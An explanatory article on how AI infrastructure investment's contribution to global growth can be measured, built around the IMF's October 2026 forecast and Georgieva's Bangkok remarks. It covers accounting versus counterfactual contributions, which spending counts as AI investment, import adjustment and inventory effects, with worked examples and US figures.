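# How the IMF measured AI investment's contribution to global growth in October 2026

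## What the IMF said about AI and global growth in October 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organisation of 191 member countries, lends to governments in financial trouble and publishes regular forecasts for the world economy. At the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok on 12 October 2026, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that investment in AI infrastructure (roughly, data centers and the chips, servers, cooling and power they need) was keeping global growth at around 3 percent despite an energy shock from war in the Middle East. The next day the IMF published a new forecast of 3.1 percent global growth for the year.

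The 3 percent figure is growth for the whole world economy. Georgieva credited AI investment with keeping growth near that level, but she did not say how much of the growth comes from AI. The answer depends on how AI's contribution is defined.

### GDP, growth and the World Economic Outlook

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year or a quarter. Nothing is counted twice, so the flour in a loaf of bread counts only as part of the loaf. Real growth is the change in GDP after adjusting for inflation. If a country's output sells for 5 percent more than it did last year and prices have risen by 2 percent, the country is producing about 3 percent more. The IMF calculates world growth by averaging countries' real growth rates, with more weight on bigger economies.

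A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. World growth of 3.5 percent in 2025 and 3.1 percent in 2026 is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or about 11 percent of the 2025 rate. People often say "percent" for both, which can make claims about AI's effect on growth ambiguous. "AI adds half a percent to growth of 3 percent" could mean that growth becomes 3.015 percent, but speakers nearly always mean that it becomes 3.5 percent.

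The IMF publishes its forecasts in the World Economic Outlook (WEO). Full editions come out in April and October, and shorter updates covering fewer countries come out in January and July, as an official explained at the *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026). The October edition, *World Economic Outlook* (2026), is subtitled *Resilience Under Strain, Urgent Choices*. IMF staff write the WEO, and its views are theirs, not necessarily those of the Executive Directors who represent the member countries. The directors discussed this edition on 28 September, two weeks before Georgieva spoke in Bangkok, so the forecast she was talking about already existed.

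The IMF staff's central projection, or baseline, assumes that oil will average $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027, and that governments will stick to their established policies. According to the Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), the projections also assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

### The statement of 12 October

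Georgieva's remark followed months of similar statements from the IMF. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) described steady but uneven growth, with headwinds from the war and tailwinds from technology. By late August, Georgieva was speaking of a "tug of war" between the Middle East and AI, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026). In Singapore on 7 October, she said the world economy was "being pulled in two directions", down by a supply shock in energy and up by a demand shock from AI, according to IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026).

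A supply shock is a sudden change in production costs or in how much producers can deliver. A demand shock is a sudden change in how much people and firms want to buy. Costly oil lowers output and a rush to build data centers raises it, but both tend to raise prices.

Reuters' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026) quotes Georgieva in Bangkok calling the AI boom a "demand shock, an investment shock" and saying that this shift "is what is keeping the world economy growing at around 3%", despite the drag from the energy shock. She also gave ranges for Asia, where much of the hardware comes from. The boom could raise growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in the region's advanced economies and by 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones. Reuters gives no year or method for these regional ranges, which are its only figures for AI's effect on growth.

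The wording of the IMF's claim changed slightly between reports. Stan (2026) wrote in *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* that AI spending was "helping" the world economy grow by about 3 percent. "Helping" is weaker than "keeping" and easier to misread, since a hurried reader may think there would be no growth without AI. A day later, Lawder (2026) wrote in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that strong AI investment "offsets" the energy shock. If "offsets" means "cancels in full", it is hard to reconcile with world growth 0.4 points lower than in 2025, unless something else caused the slowdown. A partial offset would fit the lower growth without another cause.

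### The forecasts of 13 October

The IMF's headline figure for world growth has barely changed in 2026. Growth was 3.5 percent in 2025, and the IMF's three forecasts since the war began are below.

| Forecast published in | World growth in 2026 (percent) | World growth in 2027 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| July 2026 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| October 2026 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast global growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, assuming a limited conflict. The conflict then dragged on and oil stayed above $100 a barrel, yet by October the forecast was back at 3.1 percent. Something offset the damage to growth, and AI is an obvious candidate.

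In August, Xinhua reported, Georgieva listed several reasons besides AI why the energy shock had done less harm than the IMF feared: countries drew down oil and gas reserves, producers outside the Gulf pumped more, renewable capacity had grown, some places went back to coal, and consumers cut their use more than expected. The match between April and October therefore shows that the world economy held up better than the course of the war would have suggested, but not how much of that was due to AI.

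The increase from July's forecast of 3.0 percent to 3.1 percent is more closely linked to AI. Lawder attributes it largely to continued strong investment in AI infrastructure, which led the IMF to raise its forecasts for the advanced economies building AI platforms and especially for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. The 0.1 point revision reflects only what forecasters learned since July, not AI's whole contribution to growth. The July forecast already included the technology boom, so whatever AI was adding by then is part of the 3.0 percent.

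Growth is diverging across countries even though the global average is steady. The IMF expects growth of 2.3 percent in the United States, 1.1 percent in the euro area and 4.5 percent in China. Growth in advanced economies rises slightly, from 2.0 percent in 2025 to 2.1 percent in 2026, while growth in emerging and developing economies falls from 4.5 to 3.7 percent, so the world's slowdown comes entirely from the poorer group. The WEO describes growth as "being reallocated across countries", as quoted by the Associated Press. Now 32 economies account for 95 percent of growth, compared with 54 in April, and the IMF cut its forecasts for roughly 47 percent of economies, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). A typical country may therefore be getting very little of whatever AI adds to global growth.

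### Three meanings of "AI's contribution to growth"

Economists use the word "contribution" for at least three quantities, and they can differ a good deal in size.

One is an accounting share. National accountants split GDP into components, such as household consumption and investment, and assign each component its part of total growth. For AI-related investment, leaving imports aside for the moment, the sum is

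$$\text{contribution} = \frac{\text{AI investment this year} - \text{AI investment last year}}{\text{GDP last year}}$$

with everything in constant prices. Take an invented world that produced 1,000 last year and 1,031 this year, and whose AI investment went from 10 to 14. Growth is 3.1 percent. AI investment contributes 4 out of 1,000, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about 13 percent of all growth. What counts here is the rise in spending. If the same world invests 14 again next year, the contribution drops to zero, although its builders are putting up as many data centers as before. This is why the IMF's assumption that the boom moderates matters: AI spending can stay enormous and still stop adding to growth.

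The second quantity is the income that a country earns by supplying AI hardware. When a firm in the United States buys servers full of Korean memory chips, the spending is American investment, but part of the income goes to Korean workers and shareholders. For an exporter such as Thailand, this income may be the main way the boom affects its economy, even if hardly anyone builds a data center there. For the world as a whole, adding supplier income to the accounting share would count the chips twice, because both measure the same output, one as the producer's income and the other as the buyer's spending.

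The counterfactual gap is actual growth minus the growth the world would have had without the boom. Economists can't observe that world, so they have to estimate the gap, usually with a model. It need not equal the accounting share. It may be smaller, because some of the electricians, turbines and loans that went into data centers would have been used elsewhere. The WEO describes this kind of pressure. 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a detailed account in the Chinese financial daily China Securities Journal, reports the staff's observation that the build-out has raised demand for capital goods, construction services, land, energy and skilled labor before any broad gain in productivity. Georgieva advised many central banks to adopt a "prudently hawkish bias", meaning a lean towards higher interest rates, and cited the AI boom as one of several sources of inflation. Higher rates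 hold back other investment. But the gap may also be larger than the accounting share, because people who earn money from the boom spend it on other things, which also raises output. In the invented world above, an accounting contribution of 0.4 points could go with a counterfactual gap of 0.2 or 0.6.

On 12 October, Georgieva said that AI investment "is what is keeping" global growth at around 3 percent. This is a claim about the counterfactual gap, meaning that growth would be lower without that investment. She was not assigning AI a share of the 3 percentage points or describing the income of Asian suppliers, though she went on to praise their gains. Her ranges for Asia are closer to a mixture of the counterfactual gap and supplier income, because they describe the boom's effect on growth in places where much of that effect comes through hardware sales.

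Her claim, in its ordinary sense, implies that growth would have been at least a few tenths of a point lower without the boom. If it would have been 2.9 percent, people would still call it "around 3", and the boom would not be keeping it there. The claim sets no upper limit on the difference, so it would be true whether the boom added 0.3 points or 1 point.

The IMF was more exact about energy. Silvana Tenreyro, its director of research, told the press on 13 October that world growth would have been 2.5 percent instead of 3.1 percent if energy markets had not adjusted to the war, as the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026) reported. This is a complete counterfactual, because she gave both the factor removed and the resulting growth rate, which is 0.6 points lower. The 2.5 percent figure concerns oil and gas supply, so it would be a mistake to quote it as growth without AI.

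### Whether the WEO gives a single figure for AI

There is no known equivalent for AI. The IMF's list of charts and tables for the October edition includes a chart on the boom in AI trade and its concentration, another on the value added that spills over to other countries from Korea's and Taiwan's technology exports, and a decomposition of inflation into its drivers. It does not include a decomposition of world growth into AI and everything else.

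The titles alone don't show whether the IMF estimated AI investment's contribution to global growth, since an estimate could appear in the text of the first chapter, which has a section on the sources of the economy's resilience, or in one panel of a chart with a broader title. But the AI figures in the press accounts measure other things. One is the share of AI hardware and related products in world goods trade, which is more than a tenth. 中国证券报 also reports a scenario in which AI investment exceeds the baseline and produces larger gains sooner, raising world GDP 0.6 percent above the baseline by 2029. That figure describes the level of GDP three years on, relative to a baseline that already includes the 2026 boom.

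At the annual meetings in October 2025, Georgieva said that AI would contribute between 0.1 and 0.8 percent to global growth, presumably meaning percentage points (China Daily, 2025). She was talking about the productivity gains that could come from using AI, whereas the Bangkok statement was about the money firms are spending to build it. The range therefore doesn't supply the missing global figure, although its upper end matches the 0.8 points she gave a year later for emerging Asia.

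## Which spending counts as AI-related investment

To measure how much AI investment adds to growth, economists first have to decide which spending to count. The national accounts, the statistics from which GDP comes, have no line for AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, has separate categories for three types of powered circular saw blade but none for AI products alone, as its economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak pointed out in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They do not regard AI as a type of asset. Companies that pursue AI spend money on things such as computers, software and research, and statisticians record this spending in those categories along with all other spending of the same kind.

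A purchase counts as investment if a business will use the asset in production for more than a year. The BEA sorts such assets into structures, equipment and intellectual property, according to The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*. An AI data center includes all three: the building is a structure, the servers are equipment and the software is intellectual property. Electricity doesn't count as investment because the data center uses it up at once.

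Every estimate of AI-related investment is a proxy. Economists pick categories that contain a lot of AI spending, then either accept the non-AI spending in them or try to subtract it.

### The asset classes

Most of the money spent on an AI data center goes on servers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga put the cost of a server rack with 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that. The US national accounts include servers in "computers and peripheral equipment", a category that also covers ordinary office computers. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians could misclassify AI servers as intermediate inputs, which are goods used up in producing something else, and so not count them as investment.

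Some economists separate AI servers from office computers by extending the spending trend from before 2023 and counting any spending above it as AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the US Federal Reserve, describe this method in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) and warn that it may become less reliable over time. If companies replace more old laptops than usual in 2026, the method counts the extra laptops as AI.

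Communications equipment includes the networking gear that lets thousands of servers work on one model, but also mobile phones and broadcast transmitters. Soto and colleagues exclude the whole category from their estimate, which avoids counting phones and transmitters but also omits the networking gear.

Software is a larger category than computers (about three times as large in the United States in 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues), and its AI share is harder to determine. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a telephone company that pays $100 for customer service software that includes AI. The whole $100 counts as investment in software, and the accounts do not record how much of the value comes from the AI.

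The software category also leaves out much of what companies pay to use AI. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. Because the license is short, the $25 counts as an intermediate input, not investment. It still reaches GDP as part of the $100 program, but the investment figures don't show that an AI company earned it.

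Research and development (R&D) also counts as investment, so the figures can include the salaries of people who design models and chips. They can also include the cloud computing that a lab buys to train a model, if the lab records it as R&D. But according to the IMF article *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (March 2026), the costs of training large models often count as current expenses rather than investment. The R&D category also includes the research budgets of drug companies and carmakers.

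Surveys could in principle separate AI research from other R&D. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation, whose surveys supply the BEA's R&D figures, asked companies about AI for the first time, and 2,590 of them reported some spending. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak noted in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026) that the foundation has not asked consistently since. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts American investment in AI R&D at about 90 billion euros, which is large enough to matter.

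The US Census Bureau publishes a monthly figure for private data center construction. This is probably the closest thing to a measure of AI investment in American statistics, but the same buildings also host websites and company databases. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues thought that such conventional services still brought in most of the big cloud companies' revenue. The figure also leaves out the servers, which cost far more than the buildings.

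Power and cooling are the hardest to attribute to AI. Soto and colleagues use investment in power facilities as their proxy for power, and acknowledge that it includes electrical works for factories and utilities unrelated to AI. A new power line may serve both a data center and the town next to it, with no obvious share of the cost to assign to AI. Their estimate has no separate category for cooling, so cooling counts only when it is included in another category, such as the cost of a building.

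### Chips and double counting

Semiconductors appear on most lists of AI spending, but an economist who has counted a server should not also count the chips inside it. Suppose a chipmaker sells a chip for $30,000 to a server maker, which adds $10,000 of other parts and work and sells the server to a cloud company for $40,000. Investment is $40,000. Adding the price of the chip would give $70,000, which counts the chip twice. The chip is an intermediate input, and the BEA (2026) likewise describes semiconductors as materials.

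Double counting is easy with company data. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reports its sales, and the cloud companies that end up with the chips report what they spend, so adding the two figures counts the same chips twice. Trade data can also lead to double counting, because a memory chip can cross one border on its own and another inside a finished server.

Some spending on making chips does count as investment. Highfill and colleagues class both the machines in a chip factory and the knowledge from chip research as capital because they last for years. If a Korean company builds a new factory because AI firms want more memory, the factory is investment even though the chips it makes are not. Whether the factory counts as AI investment depends on how far back along the supply chain the economist wants to go.

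The IMF article from March objects to treating chips as intermediate goods, on the ground that they carry valuable intellectual property. This is a fair criticism of what the statistics show, but it doesn't justify counting chips separately, because a server's price already covers what its maker paid for the chip, including the chip's design.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

Economists measuring a contribution to GDP usually start from national-accounts categories, because these already add up to GDP. The categories cover private as well as listed companies, include only investment made inside the country, and exclude intermediate inputs. They also include imported equipment, which economists then have to adjust for.

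The main weakness of official investment categories is that they are too broad. Many claims in 2025 that AI was driving American growth relied on "information processing equipment and software", which includes computers and software that have nothing to do with AI. Carpinelli and colleagues put this spending at about 4 percent of US GDP. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates AI investment at 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026, including data center buildings, which the official category leaves out. If Goldman is roughly right, more than half of the official category is ordinary IT spending.

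**Company capex**, the capital expenditure that firms report to investors, is available sooner and is more specific. It shows what each company spent last quarter and what it plans to spend next. The most quoted figure is for the US hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, which analysts expect to spend $794 billion in 2026, according to Goldman.

Capex includes everything a company buys for long-term use, not only AI equipment. Amazon, usually the biggest spender, also builds warehouses. Soto and colleagues report that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. AI accounts for a much larger share of new spending, since old warehouses stay on the books for years. Amazon's chief executive said that the "vast majority" of the more than $100 billion planned for 2025 would go to AI.

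Goldman counts only the hyperscalers' spending above its 2022 level, because its analysts believe AI accounts for nearly all of the increase since then. This resembles the trend method for computers, except that the trend is flat. If Amazon would have built more warehouses in 2026 than in 2022 even without AI, the method counts spending on the extra ones as AI investment.

Leasing can make the total too low or too high. The hyperscalers increasingly rent data centers from other companies, and ordinary rent is not capex, so their figures can leave out buildings that exist only because of their demand. But accountants treat some long leases, called finance leases, much like purchases, so the tenant and the owner may both count the same data center in their capex. Goldman Sachs removes finance leases where it can, but some companies do not report them separately.

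Capex figures also cover a company's spending worldwide, while a country's GDP includes only investment made within its borders. Microsoft planned to invest about $80 billion in AI data centers in its 2025 financial year, with more than half of it in the United States. A data center it builds in Ireland counts toward Microsoft's capex and Irish investment, but not American investment. Goldman estimates that the $794 billion overstates AI investment in the United States by about $200 billion. The figure also understates the world total by about $200 billion because it leaves out private companies and firms based in other countries.

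**Lists of traded products** use customs records. Most countries classify goods by the same international codes, so researchers can follow hardware across borders and compare countries whose national accounts have little detail. The codes do not separate AI chips from other chips, as Highfill and colleagues point out for US data. Customs records also leave out buildings, as well as servers made and installed in the same country. The records are better suited to tracing who sells hardware to whom than to measuring investment.

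Goldman compared its capex estimate with two others. One used the profits of companies exposed to AI, and the other combined official investment data with trade data. Both came to around $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the United States, close to the bank's own figures. This agreement supports the arithmetic more than the choice of what to count as AI investment, because the capex and profit estimates both treat growth beyond a 2022 benchmark as a sign of AI. If something else also drove technology companies' growth after 2022, both estimates would tend to be too high.

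### The IMF's wording in 2026

The IMF has used several names for this spending in 2026, and they do not all refer to the same thing. In January, the *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) listed "technology investment" among the forces supporting growth. An IMF commentary on the forecast described a surge in information technology (IT) investment, "especially in artificial intelligence", and said that IT investment as a share of US output was at its highest since 2001. That share is a statistical measure, but it covers all IT investment, not only AI.

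In the April WEO, the IMF listed customs codes for "technology" exports. The list covers computers and their parts, but also the whole customs chapter for electrical machinery, which includes telephones and cables. Another researcher could apply this definition, but it defines exports and is much wider than AI. The same WEO chapter mentions strong growth in American "technology-related spending" without listing any categories for it.

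By October, the IMF's wording had narrowed to AI. Business Standard's *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits* (2026) describes Georgieva as discussing "AI infrastructure investment". According to 中国证券报, the October WEO mentions spending on semiconductors, data centers, cloud infrastructure, power generation, grid connections and cooling systems.

The October list is part of the WEO's description of the boom's pressure on resources. It would not work as a statistical definition because its six items overlap. The chips are inside the servers, the servers are inside the data centers, and the data centers make up most of the cloud infrastructure, so adding up the items would count some of the chips several times.

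The list also leaves out software and R&D. Soto and colleagues estimate that software and computers are the two largest positive contributors to growth in the United States. An economist who checks Georgieva's statement about infrastructure against that estimate is therefore comparing different kinds of spending.

The same WEO contains a statistic that must rest on some list of products. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for "computer chips and other AI-related equipment". As in April, the statistic measures trade in hardware. The IMF's statements in January, April and October only describe AI investment worldwide.

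### The $2 trillion estimate

In its annual report, the IMF said private AI investment worldwide could exceed $2 trillion in 2026, according to 界面's *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元，成为增长重要驱动力* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Jiemian. The estimate is hard to interpret because the article does not say which kinds of spending it includes. The $2 trillion figure is about two and a half times the expected capital spending of the US hyperscalers and twice Goldman's global estimate.

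| Estimate for 2026 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IMF annual report, reported by 界面 | over $2 trillion | Private AI investment worldwide, categories not stated |
| Goldman Sachs, world | about $1 trillion | AI-related capex by listed and major private companies, wherever they are based |
| Analysts' consensus, cited by Goldman Sachs | $794 billion | All capex of the US hyperscalers, at home and abroad, AI or not |
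| Goldman Sachs, United States | $581 billion | The part of Goldman's world estimate located in the United States |

The hyperscalers' $794 billion leaves out Chinese companies and private AI firms, which explains some of the gap between it and the IMF's $2 trillion. Goldman's global estimate includes both but is still only half the IMF's figure. Goldman puts total investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, which is less than the IMF counts in a single year. Because the difference is so large, Goldman and the IMF are probably measuring different things.

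One possible explanation is that the IMF counted a wider range of assets, such as software, R&D and power plants. Another is that it included financial investment. When a venture capital fund buys shares in an AI startup, people call that "AI investment", but the fund has only exchanged money for part of the company. The money becomes fixed investment when the startup uses it to buy servers or pay researchers, so counting both the shares and the servers would count the same money twice.

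The choice of boundary has a large effect on AI's measured contribution to growth. Goldman's $1 trillion is 0.9 percent of world GDP, so $2 trillion would be about 1.8 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that AI investment grew by half this year and prices did not change. On the narrower boundary, investment would have risen from about $670 billion to $1 trillion, contributing roughly 0.3 percentage points to world growth. On the wider one, it would have risen from about $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, contributing roughly 0.6 points, or about a fifth of world growth of 3.1 percent.

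In practice the difference might be smaller, because a broader definition of AI-related investment usually adds slower-growing spending. If the IMF's figure includes purchases of shares, the figure cannot be used in this calculation.

### The 2025 System of National Accounts

A new version of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rules for calculating GDP, will make some AI spending easier to see. Klyuev and Tebrake note in *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy* that the SNA was last overhauled in 2008, before most of today's AI tools existed. A guidance note from the UN Statistics Division, written for the revision, says that the 2008 version does not mention AI.

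The 2025 SNA introduces a separate entry for AI under computer software, according to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. This "of which" entry shows how much of a country's software investment is AI without changing the total. Statisticians will value AI software at its market price if a company bought it, and at the cost of making it if the company developed it for its own use.

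The standard also treats data as an asset that businesses produce. If a company pays staff to collect and clean a large dataset for its own long-term use, the cost can now count as investment. Unlike the AI entry, this change can raise measured investment and GDP. The new accounts will show data and databases separately from software, partly because companies often cannot split the cost of a database from the cost of the data in it.

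Neither change produces a figure for the kind of investment Georgieva was describing. Servers are still counted as computers and data centers as structures, and the classification of power plants does not change. A country could follow the new rules and still not know how much of its server spending was for AI. Statisticians will also have to decide how to classify a program that is only partly AI, such as the telephone company's customer service software.

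No statistics office is known to have moved its main GDP figures to the new standard. A United Nations resolution (2025) asked for the standard to be published in six languages and called on member states to support its implementation. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, is revising the European rules to match, according to a notice carried by EU Reporter. Statistics Canada has worked on estimates of data as an asset since 2019, according to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025), a conference abstract from the International Statistical Institute. Estimating the value of AI software is at an earlier stage, and the IMF describes experiments with such estimates as a high-priority next step.

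## How AI investment enters one country's GDP

A country can spend heavily on AI but raise its GDP only slightly if it imports much of the hardware. The clearest case is the United States, where Goldman Sachs estimates that more than half of the world's AI investment takes place. Factories in Asia and Mexico make many of the servers, however, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

### Why economists subtract imports

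Economists usually calculate GDP by adding up what everyone buys. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) gives the textbook equation:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. Investment covers fixed investment, such as servers and buildings, and changes in inventories, the stocks of goods that firms hold. When a cloud company buys a server, the price goes into I.

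Imports don't reduce GDP, even though the GDP formula subtracts them. The FRED Blog (2018) uses the example of a household that spends $30,000 on an imported car. Consumption and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP doesn't change. It shouldn't, because GDP measures domestic production and the car was built abroad.

The same thing happens with every import. Each kind of spending has a domestic part and a foreign part, so the equation can also take this form:

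$$\text{GDP} = (C_d + C_f) + (I_d + I_f) + (G_d + G_f) + (X_d + X_f) - M$$

The four foreign parts add up to M, so subtracting M leaves only the domestic parts. Statisticians could in principle add up the domestic parts directly, but a company's records show what it paid for a server and rarely where each component came from. It is easier to count all the spending and subtract total imports, which customs offices already record.

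Imported AI equipment is subtracted from GDP as an import and added as investment or inventories, so buying it leaves measured GDP about the same. Journalists sometimes treat the subtraction as an economic effect. According to *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, AI spending is holding back American growth because imported equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off it in the third quarter of 2026. That may be a fair estimate of the subtraction, but it leaves out the addition.

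Imports can reduce output by replacing domestic sales. If a cloud company switches from a domestic server maker to a foreign one, domestic production falls because the domestic maker loses the sale, not because the GDP formula subtracts imports.

### Growth depends on the change in investment

To find how much one component adds to growth, economists multiply its share of GDP in the previous period by its real growth:

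$$\text{contribution} = \frac{\text{AI investment last year}}{\text{GDP last year}} \times \text{real growth of AI investment}$$

At constant prices, this equals the rise in investment divided by last year's GDP.

American figures for 2025 show how the formula works. The closest official category to AI hardware is information processing equipment. Investment in it made up 1.73 percent of GDP at the end of 2024 and was 21.9 percent higher in real terms in 2025 than in 2024. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.38 percentage points. The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) uses a more exact version of the calculation and puts the contribution at 0.37 points. Software added 0.26 points, and total GDP growth was 2.1 percent.

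Investment adds to growth only when it rises, however high it already is. In the third quarter of 2025, American firms were buying information processing equipment at a rate of $630 billion a year, $45 billion more than in the first quarter. Yet the equipment contributed only 0.17 percentage points to growth in the third quarter, compared with 0.89 in the first, because the annual rate of spending rose by $24 billion in the third quarter and by $68 billion in the first.

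### A worked example

Country A is an invented economy whose GDP was 1,000 last year. Its AI investment rises from 20 to 30, and its imports of AI equipment rise from 12 to 19. Prices do not change.

| | Last year | This year | Change | Effect on growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 20 | 30 | +10 | +1.0 |
| Imported AI equipment | 12 | 19 | +7 | −0.7 |
| Domestic part of AI investment | 8 | 11 | +3 | +0.3 |

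AI investment was 2 percent of GDP and grew by 50 percent, so its gross contribution to GDP growth was 1.0 percentage point. Imported AI equipment was 1.2 percent of GDP and grew by 58 percent, which subtracted 0.7 points. The import-adjusted contribution was therefore 0.3 points.

If country A's GDP grows by 2 percent, AI investment accounts for 50 percent of that growth on the gross measure and 15 percent on the import-adjusted measure, and both figures are arithmetically correct.

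The 50 percent is not strictly a share of growth, because the gross contributions of all the components include spending on foreign goods and so add up to more than total growth. In the United States in 2025, consumption contributed 1.78 points, investment 0.36, government 0.19 and exports 0.17, according to the BEA. These add up to 2.50 points, but the economy grew by 2.1 percent. Imports, which contributed −0.39 points, account for the difference. The import-adjusted figure is therefore better for measuring how much of a country's growth came from AI investment, while the gross figure is better for describing how fast firms are increasing their spending.

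If country A invests 30 and imports 19 again next year, the gross and import-adjusted contributions are both zero. If investment then falls back to 20 and imports to 12, the gross contribution is −1.0 point and the import-adjusted one is −0.3. In the accounts, at least, a country that imports most of its hardware gains less from a boom and loses less when the boom ends.

In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn writes that the end of the boom would have little net effect on US GDP if investment and imports have similar knock-on effects on the rest of the economy. He adds that it could still do damage through the stock market, because households tend to spend less when their shares lose value. The contribution formula does not capture that drop in spending, which would appear under consumption.

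### The import adjustment in the United States

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) points out that most of the investment in American data centers is spent on imports. To calculate an import-adjusted contribution, economists need a figure for imported AI equipment, but trade statistics have no such category. Chinn therefore uses the nearest categories available, comparing investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. For the third quarter of 2026, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that the positive contribution from investment and the negative contribution from imports were about equal in size, so they almost cancel.

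This subtraction may be too large, because some imported chips go into cars, some imported computers go to households, and some imported parts leave the country again. American exports of computers and parts rose from an annual rate of $79 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $114 billion a year later, according to *Exports of goods*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. An imported part that leaves in an exported server adds to exports, not to American investment, so it should not be subtracted from investment.

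Other gaps have the opposite effect. Chinn's list of imports leaves out foreign networking gear, transformers and cooling systems. His measure of investment leaves out data center construction, much of which is done by local builders, although he says including it up to 2025 would not change the overall picture.

The BEA publishes one series that already accounts for imports, the contribution of "final sales of computers". The BEA defines final sales of domestic product as the worldwide final sales of American production. They include exports but exclude imports and goods that firms hold in inventories. The table compares this series, from FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*, with the gross contribution of information processing equipment. The last column shows the volume of imports, from FRED's *Real Imports of goods*. All the figures predate the BEA's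 annual update of September 2026.

| Quarter | Information processing equipment, gross (points) | Final sales of computers (points) | Imports of computers and parts (billions of 2017 dollars, annual rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 372 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 393 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.66 | −0.31 | 473 |
| Q1 2026 | about 0.8 | −0.09 | 574 |

The figure of 0.8 for early 2026 is converted from FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Private Fixed Investment*, which gives 4.74 points for information processing equipment in that quarter. Those points measure the equipment's contribution to the growth of fixed investment. Fixed investment is a little under 18 percent of GDP, so the contribution to GDP growth is about 0.8 points. Quoting 4.74 as the contribution to GDP growth would overstate it almost sixfold.

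In the middle of 2025, imports made little difference. Computers alone contributed a gross 0.38 points in the second quarter and 0.34 in the third, according to FRED, which is close to the contribution of final sales. Computers contributed more than the whole equipment category because other equipment in it pulled the total down. Imports then surged, and in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the gross contribution was the highest in the table while final sales of computers reduced growth. When imports slipped to 540 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the contribution of final sales rose again to 0.37 points.

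The contribution formula gives a rough estimate of how much imports subtracted from GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. In the third quarter, the United States was importing computers and parts at a rate of $358 billion a year, or 1.15 percent of GDP, according to FRED's *Imports of goods*. The volume then grew by 20 percent in three months. This growth subtracted about 0.9 points at an annual rate, more than the 0.66 points that information processing equipment added. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the first chapter of the April WEO, similarly describes American technology spending in that quarter as strong, but with its effect on GDP offset by its high import share.

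### Equipment that is still in a warehouse

The negative figures more likely reflect some equipment that had arrived but was not yet installed than a real fall in US computer production, which would be strange during an AI boom.

The BEA gives an example on its website in which imports rise by $500 and all of the goods go into inventories. The imports subtract $500 from GDP and inventories, which are part of investment, add $500, so GDP does not change. In the same quarter, firms sell $350 of older goods from stock to households and businesses. Consumption and fixed investment together rise by $350 and inventories fall by $350. GDP again does not change, because the goods were produced in an earlier period.

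GDP is correct in both cases, but an import-adjusted contribution may not be. Suppose country A imports 4 more units of servers, which are still in boxes at the end of the year. Its AI investment is still 30, but its imports of AI equipment are now 23. Subtracting a rise of 11 in imports from a rise of 10 in investment gives a contribution of −0.1 points instead of 0.3, even though the extra imports don't change country A's production. When firms install the servers next year, the contribution will look too high.

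These swings can be large, as they were in the United States in 2025. In the first quarter, companies stocked up on foreign goods of all kinds before new tariffs took effect. Imports subtracted 4.70 percentage points from growth at an annual rate, and inventories added 2.58. In the second quarter, the fall in imports added 5.03 points, while inventories subtracted 3.44.

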